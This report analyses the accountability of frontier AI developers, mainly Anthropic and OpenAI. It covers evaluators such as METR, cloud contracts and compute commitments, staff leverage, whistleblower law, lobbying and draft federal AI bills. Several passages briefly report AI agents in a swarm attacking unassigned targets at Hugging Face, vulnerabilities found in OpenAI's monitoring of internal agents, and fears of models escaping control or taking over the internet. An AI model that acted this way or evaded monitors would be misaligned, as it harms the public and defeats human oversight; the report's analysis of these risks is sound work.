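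For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it would have had under the preset categories it announced in October. The change may make little difference in practice, since Anthropic decides what belongs in each category. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. That is unfortunate, because the division would have been unusually concrete evidence of the company's priorities.

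### Money, friends and access

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent of it, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies." METR also works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at the think tank RAND funded by Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

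Such ties are common in this small field. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and helped fund LawZero. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, was one of Anthropic's first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI committee that can hear assessors' complaints. These ties exist because people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have usually worked with those who build them. The ties can still be harmful, and Gyges may well be right that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

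METR's record is more reassuring about its independence than its connections are. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence supported it. In November, METR challenged the August report two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The headline estimate that the company was improving its models twice as fast may have pleased investors, so METR's criticism of Anthropic's own reporting is better evidence of independence. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

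Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes companies' redactions. Cutting METR off would embarrass a company that promotes itself as safety-conscious, so the pressure is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask. Working with several developers helps, because METR would still have work if one of them ended its access.

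METR is also very small, with a staff of about 35 according to Gyges, while Anthropic employs thousands. A team that size can answer a few well-chosen questions, but it cannot watch a whole company, and it may not be able to follow up on its own findings. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

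### Warning without the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop." METR, one such evaluator, said in 2024 that it had never meant to claim that it audited developers or provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic, however, compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. This comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them.

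Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision also began as an agreement among banks, and that legislators made it binding only later. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 what governments could do for embedded evaluators, including who should pay them, what they should see and how they can stay independent. Public money would remove much of the worry about donors, and with a legal right of entry, evaluators would no longer need a developer's goodwill. The White House Accord of September includes a commitment by companies to use outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

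Even without formal authority, evaluators can help people who have it. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's accountability, because in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew well before outsiders found out. An evaluator inside the company can shorten that delay for directors, regulators and the public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that METR had to leave out.

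## How much power do investors, suppliers and staff have?

A developer can refuse outside evaluators permission to do their work, but it cannot train models without its cloud suppliers and researchers. Neither suppliers nor researchers can formally halt a release, but a supplier's contract can make slowing down expensive, and researchers can leave for a rival.

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over information about their deals. Its staff report a year later, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, was the first official account of the suppliers' influence. It described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares or part of the developers' revenue, along with some exclusivity and rights to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of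 the investment on the investor's cloud. FTC staff warned that these terms could make it costly to change supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In March 2025 Britain's competition authority found that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but did not control the company. A few months earlier, it had decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. The authority was concerned with competition in both cases, so it did not examine whether a supplier could affect a decision about safety.

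### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) published the main terms of its new contract with OpenAI the same day, and Microsoft (2026) announced changes to the contract the following April.

| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for software developers only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally appear first on Azure |
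| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology can do, up to a total cap |

OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI, because both companies had a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI could have ended its payments and Microsoft's exclusivity by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had reason to deny for as long as possible that AGI had arrived.

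The April changes removed most of the panel's purpose, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concludes that the AGI clause is gone. It is less certain what happened to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which under the 2025 terms lasted until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The April announcement does not mention those rights.

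Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models matter for safety because they extended to models that OpenAI built only for research or internal use. Neither announcement explains whether Microsoft could offer customers a model that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had held back. The 2025 terms mention "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but not who decides what is appropriate.

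Microsoft's exclusive rights did not stop OpenAI from finding a second big supplier. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. By the end of July, Amazon had invested the full amount and held about 5 percent of OpenAI, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

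Microsoft may have given way because it depends on OpenAI too. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an estimate of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue. Cutting off OpenAI's computers would therefore hurt Microsoft badly, as would a long pause at OpenAI. This income gives Microsoft little reason to use its contractual influence in favor of caution.

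### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on September 30, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, but the holding gives Amazon no vote for directors. Contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that each investor can waive its own cap. According to Anthropic's prospectus, these non-voting shares generally become voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. A buyer of Amazon's shares could therefore gain votes that Amazon doesn't have, but the founders would still outvote that buyer.

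Google and Amazon have more influence through the money they have promised but not yet paid. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more by 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. If Anthropic misses the targets, Google can defer that part of the money. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in April and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A pause that reduced revenue or delayed new data centers could therefore cut off financing just when Anthropic needed it. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't tell how likely that is.

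For now this gives Google little power over Anthropic. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's $20 billion by June 30 and has plenty of other cash. It also says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power, buy its models and develop competing ones. Anthropic also buys computing power from SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX's AI subsidiary and expects the bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Elon Musk could take a large amount of computing power away from a rival within three months. That would be expensive for SpaceX, since Cape Fear Advisors calculate that a year of these payments equals about 63 percent of its revenue.

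Disclosure rules based on voting power don't cover relationships like these well. Anthropic's prospectus has sections on its principal shareholders and on dealings with related parties, but both are defined by voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors note that the company's largest business relationships therefore fall outside these sections. Investors can find the contracts elsewhere in the filing, but they have to piece the relationships together themselves.

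### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which covers future leases of computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total in the same October filing at roughly $800 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* predates the filing and counts only deals signed in those 11 months.

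In October, Anthropic left the total for its purchase and lease commitments blank. On November 2, in the first amendment to its prospectus, it reported $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The second amendment raised this to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

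Anthropic could escape some of these payments, since $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Its firmest commitments are to the three big cloud companies. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic must pay these amounts even if it doesn't use the computers, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver some of the capacity.

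OpenAI has promised similar amounts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most have no published cancellation terms, so it is harder to estimate how much a pause would cost OpenAI.

### Why a long pause is expensive

Fixed payments put pressure on a developer because its income can fall. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic held back new models while its rivals released better ones, it could lose customers within weeks and still owe its suppliers the same amount. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

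The November filings show roughly how long Anthropic could meet its commitments if a pause stopped its revenue from growing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. Commitments due in the twelve months from October 2026 come to $70.7 billion, slightly more than that annual revenue. Anthropic expects commitments to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves $380.9 billion over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year.

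Anthropic's operating costs besides computing ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. If revenue stayed flat, the company would be short by about $26 billion in the first year (70.7 + 23 − 67.8) and about $72 billion in each later year (117 + 23 − 67.8). It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which would last until about the spring of 2029. The stock market listing could add at most about another year.

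This crude calculation spreads the later payments evenly, ignores new borrowing and assumes that Anthropic cancels no contracts, although ending the SpaceX contracts alone could save up to $37 billion a year. It also assumes that revenue stays flat during a pause, when it might fall. But the result suggests that Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months, but not to pause for several years. It would need to roughly double its revenue to cover the average payments after the first year along with its other costs.

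Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That leaves some room for caution, because growth could fall well short of expectations before Anthropic could no longer afford the payments. A pause would also cost Anthropic much less if every developer joined, since customers would have no better model to switch to.

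Anthropic could have kept more freedom by renting computers for shorter periods, but that costs much more. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, the main reason it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. Some suppliers let it postpone payment instead. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of chip rent as debt, at 9 percent interest compounded quarterly. After five years, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion.

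None of this requires a supplier to object to a safety decision, or even to know about it.

### Hiring a startup's leaders and licensing its technology

A large technology firm can also acquire most of what makes a startup valuable without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the startup's roughly 70 staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection's investors made a modest profit, and the company continued as a much smaller business.

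Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and its charter remained in force after Microsoft hired the people who had built its models. But Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, and its directors had no duty to follow that charter. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that hiring the team and licensing Inflection's technology amounted to a merger, but it allowed the deal because it saw little harm to competition.

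Google made a similar deal that August with the chatbot startup Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021 partly because it had been too cautious to release a chatbot he had helped build.

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy the coding startup Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. According to press reports, one obstacle was that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given it access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers and licensed its technology for about $2.4 billion. If the reports are right, Microsoft's contract helped to block the acquisition even though Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board.

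These deals are quick, and they usually avoid the advance review that American law requires for large acquisitions. They also limit what a startup's investors can do. Shareholders can refuse to sell the company, but if its leaders are determined to leave, a license fee may be the best offer the shareholders will get.

### Why researchers have leverage, and what their shares do to it

Few people have run the largest training projects, and much of what they know is not written down. A developer that loses them may fall months behind, while the rival that hires them catches up. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

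This leverage belongs mainly to the people who make models more capable. Losing a safety team does not delay the next model as losing those people would, which may be one reason OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power. All staff may also lose leverage as AI does more of the research. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work suggests this could happen fairly soon.

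Researchers who own shares have a reason to use their leverage to push for growth. Someone with $10 million of stock loses $1 million if a delayed model cuts the share price by a tenth. New employees usually earn their shares over several years, so those who leave in protest give up the shares they have not yet earned.

A stock market listing changes these incentives in two ways. Employees can see every day, in the share price, what caution costs them. But once they are free to sell their shares, they can move their money elsewhere and have less to lose by objecting or resigning. Anthropic's listing is too recent to show which effect is stronger.

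### The letter and warnings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Addressing the government rather than their employers makes sense if they believed that no company could safely slow down alone. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to refuse work, so the number of signatures shows how many people were worried but not how many would have quit.

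Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote him accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward systems that improve themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, chose to stay. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

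Days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed. The staff's warnings may have contributed to this, but details of the Hugging Face attack were coming out at the same time, and Amodei had long expressed similar fears. The first firm commitment that followed was to give outside evaluators access.

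Coxon's resignation drew attention to his warning but ended his access to Anthropic's work. By staying, Hubinger can keep testing the company's models and object to particular decisions, as long as he can speak without being punished.

### Protection for staff who speak up

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

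A California law in force since January 2026 partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers at least every quarter. An engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else has to rely on older, more general laws. The California law does not specifically protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

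Anthropic's listing gives its staff some additional protection. Federal law bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include a misleading statement about safety in a prospectus. This may be useful because Anthropic now tells investors a good deal about its safety framework. The law would not protect an employee for reporting a danger that the company has disclosed accurately.

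Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further. They point to the cord on a Toyota production line that any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. They also want companies to have each important decision challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome. Few people who own shares in the startup they work for would meet that condition. Protection from dismissal also does not make managers act on a warning, as two OpenAI employees apparently found when they complained about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

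### When staff pressure worked

Staff protests against Google's military work have had very different results. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against its Pentagon drone project, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not end them. Resignations over its military agreement of April 2026 did not change its course either.

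The first protest was much larger, and the contract was small enough for Google to give up easily. By 2026 Google's leaders had publicly committed themselves to national security work, and rivals were competing for the same customers. Employees who objected now had to persuade Google to abandon a strategy, which is far harder than persuading it to drop one project.

Microsoft's case is less clear. In September 2025, it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after months of staff protests and a *Guardian* investigation into the surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting, and it had already fired several of the protesters. The protests kept attention on the issue inside the company, but Microsoft probably would not have acted without the published evidence. Press coverage also came before OpenAI dropped its non-criticism agreements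 in 2024.

The clearest case of staff forcing a company to reverse a major decision was at OpenAI in 2023, when they helped to bring back Altman. Researchers who wanted to stop a dangerous model would find it harder to act together, because colleagues with shares might disagree about the danger, and the rivals most eager to hire them would want them to develop similar models.

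## How do developers try to shape the rules that govern them?

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government to help pace AI development. Their employers also lobby governments, and with far more money. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly opposed binding state rules for frontier models in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic supported some of them. Since then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for much stricter laws, but a bill his company gave to congressional offices was weaker in important ways than one already before Congress.

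### Positions on state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. Developers have also argued over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

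| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Supported the signed law, but asked for a federal one | In favor |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favorable | Endorsed | Criticized the bill, then welcomed the signed law | Fought the 2025 attempt; its own 2026 draft overrides some state laws |
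| Google | Opposed | Mostly left it to trade groups | Mostly left it to trade groups | In favor |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called the signed law a positive step | Opposed through a trade group | In favor |
| Microsoft | Little public comment | Little public comment | Little public comment | In favor |

In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the author of SB 1047 that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta feared that the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights, since a developer cannot control what others do with them. Anthropic was the most supportive of the three, but it also helped to weaken the bill by asking lawmakers to drop most enforcement that could happen before any harm had occurred. After they made several of its changes, its chief executive, Dario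 Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

OpenAI's position has also changed. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous."

OpenAI proposed a federal framework in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the proposal for specifying preemption far more fully than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess models. Eight days later, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which asked for mandatory outside testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would let a government agency block or withdraw models that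 posed an unacceptable risk.

### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 in 2024. Meta's figure covers everything it lobbies on, including privacy and child safety, so it is a poor measure of how much the company spends on AI rules.

Election spending is easier to connect to AI. Much of it goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, opposes most state regulation of AI. Its main early donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Meta set up separate committees for state races and had committed about $65 million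 to them by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules and has its own affiliated super PACs.

Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of Federal Election Commission records, which is summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, for or against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First's side supported him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

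Leading the Future became more careful after that, which The Intercept attributes to a backlash in both parties (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge, 2026). By October 26 the network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules.

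The general election went badly for the AI super PACs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Crypto groups spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Both industries' candidates won their safe races, but most of the industries' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

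Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but voters were not choosing between safety bills. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives more weight to anger over data centers. The New York primary may matter more to a state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill, because it showed that doing so can attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

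### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. First, he argued, AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

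Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, since competition law restricts agreements among rivals.
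- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call in general terms, but President Trump dismissed it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

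### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

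The bill would require outside evaluators to check each developer's models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft better on security and the risks of automated AI research, but weaker on evaluators and blocking. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards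 for evaluators or define a safe model.

The draft also required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now, because it would also limit what state legislatures and courts could do.

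The Hugging Face attack shows how high the bar for blocking a model was. By Amodei's account, the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, so the government could have blocked the models involved only by persuading a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic. Cimino wrote that lawmakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the pacing ideas were too new to include. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to rewrite the preemption section so that states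 could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

The fear of abuse is reasonable, especially for a company that had already clashed with the Trump administration. But the draft addressed it by requiring the government to prove its case before a model could be taken down. Mowshowitz would let the government stop a model first and the developer then challenge the decision quickly in court. That order seems better suited to irreversible harms, since a wrongful block would cost the developer some weeks of revenue and a judge could still correct it.

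In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process and said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This makes it less likely that the draft was his considered plan. It also means that Anthropic sent lawmakers a proposal on its most important public issue without its chief executive checking it.

### The November proposals

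Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on November 30, six weeks after the leak. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary on the essay, explains how they would work:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or testers that it licenses, would examine models and could block a release or a training run.
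- **Embedded evaluators.** They would check that safety practices work as described.
- **A speed limit.** Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.
- **Pacing.** An agency would stop models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards.

The proposed testing and pacing rules are much stronger than the October draft. Parekh points out that together they come close to a license to train, since an agency could stop a model without showing that disaster was imminent. Amodei also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes.

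Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same day. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. But Parekh found that the essay included no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Such an agreement depends on every developer continuing to comply voluntarily, and Brockman had spent the previous year financing a campaign against state rules.

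Amodei's principles are still an outline. His essay leaves open many of the details that caused most of the difficulty in the October draft, such as who must prove what to whom. Congress may take up the principles after Democrats gain control of both houses in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from the White House.

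### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public come to serve the companies they regulate. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering," and he repeated the charge against the November plan. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most from the rules.

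Rules that favor large developers usually do so by imposing a fixed cost. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, at its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, while a startup with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent. Anthropic itself made this argument in June 2025, when its co-founder Jack Clark warned that the RAISE Act's fines could endanger smaller companies.

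The Advanced AI Framework places its duties on developers of the most capable models, so most small companies would be exempt. Rivals just behind the leaders, such as Mistral, might suffer, depending on the rule.

The speed limit would probably set Anthropic back more than most developers. METR found that Anthropic's models already speed up its research considerably, and a competitor whose models help less would lose less by waiting. Capability thresholds would also affect the leader first, but they would be hardest on companies that publish model weights, because nobody can recall a published model or reliably keep safeguards on it. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese developers have published weights for their main models, while Anthropic has not.

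In September, Amodei also suggested limiting how much computing power companies use to improve models. He now prefers thresholds because they reward making a model safer. That is a good reason, but the choice also suits Anthropic, which has promised to pay for a large amount of computing power. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten export controls on chips, which help Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors.

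A common rule also benefits whoever is ahead, because the leader keeps its lead if every company waits equally long. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." The equal wait also makes the rule workable, because a developer that slowed down alone would almost certainly lose the prize, as in Gan's model.

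The charge of regulatory capture therefore explains some of Amodei's choices, but not why he would keep his company open to lawsuits or ask for an agency that could halt its training runs. The charge fits the October draft better, though not in the sense Sacks intended. The draft would have done little to burden Anthropic's rivals, but it would have protected all large developers from the states and from a federal agency with power to act quickly. The safety advocates have a stronger complaint about the draft than Sacks does, because they can point to specific clauses.

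### Legal form and commercial position

A developer's legal form has been a poor guide to its lobbying. In 2024 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, yet the company joined Google and Meta in opposing California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Musk, whose xAI had dropped its public benefit status months earlier, said the state should probably pass the bill. The same nonprofit controlled OpenAI when Altman suggested licensing in 2023 and when he warned against requiring government approval in 2025, but by then the company had a very large business to protect.

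A developer's commercial position explains more about the rules it favors, but not everything. The large technology firms sell many products in every state and have consistently wanted one national rule. Meta objected most strongly to the parts of SB 1047 that threatened open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic, both startups near the frontier, sell similar products to similar customers and still disagreed over SB 53. In the midterms, OpenAI's president and Anthropic financed opposite sides.

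The obvious remaining explanation is their leaders' beliefs, but at Anthropic these are hard to separate from business interests. In a reply to Calvin reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei lists Anthropic's support for SB 53 among its sacrifices, made when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If so, a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire scarce researchers, and this benefit may partly offset the sacrifice of supporting regulation. The leaked draft put that reputation at risk, which may be why Anthropic promised to revise it within days.

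## What can governments make each kind of developer do?

Governments can already influence AI developers without the new laws that Amodei has proposed. Two of their tools depend on a developer's legal form, because charity law covers nonprofits and the strictest disclosure rules cover companies that sell shares to the public. Safety laws, consumer protection laws and government purchasing affect every kind of developer, though not equally.

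### Attorneys general and charity law

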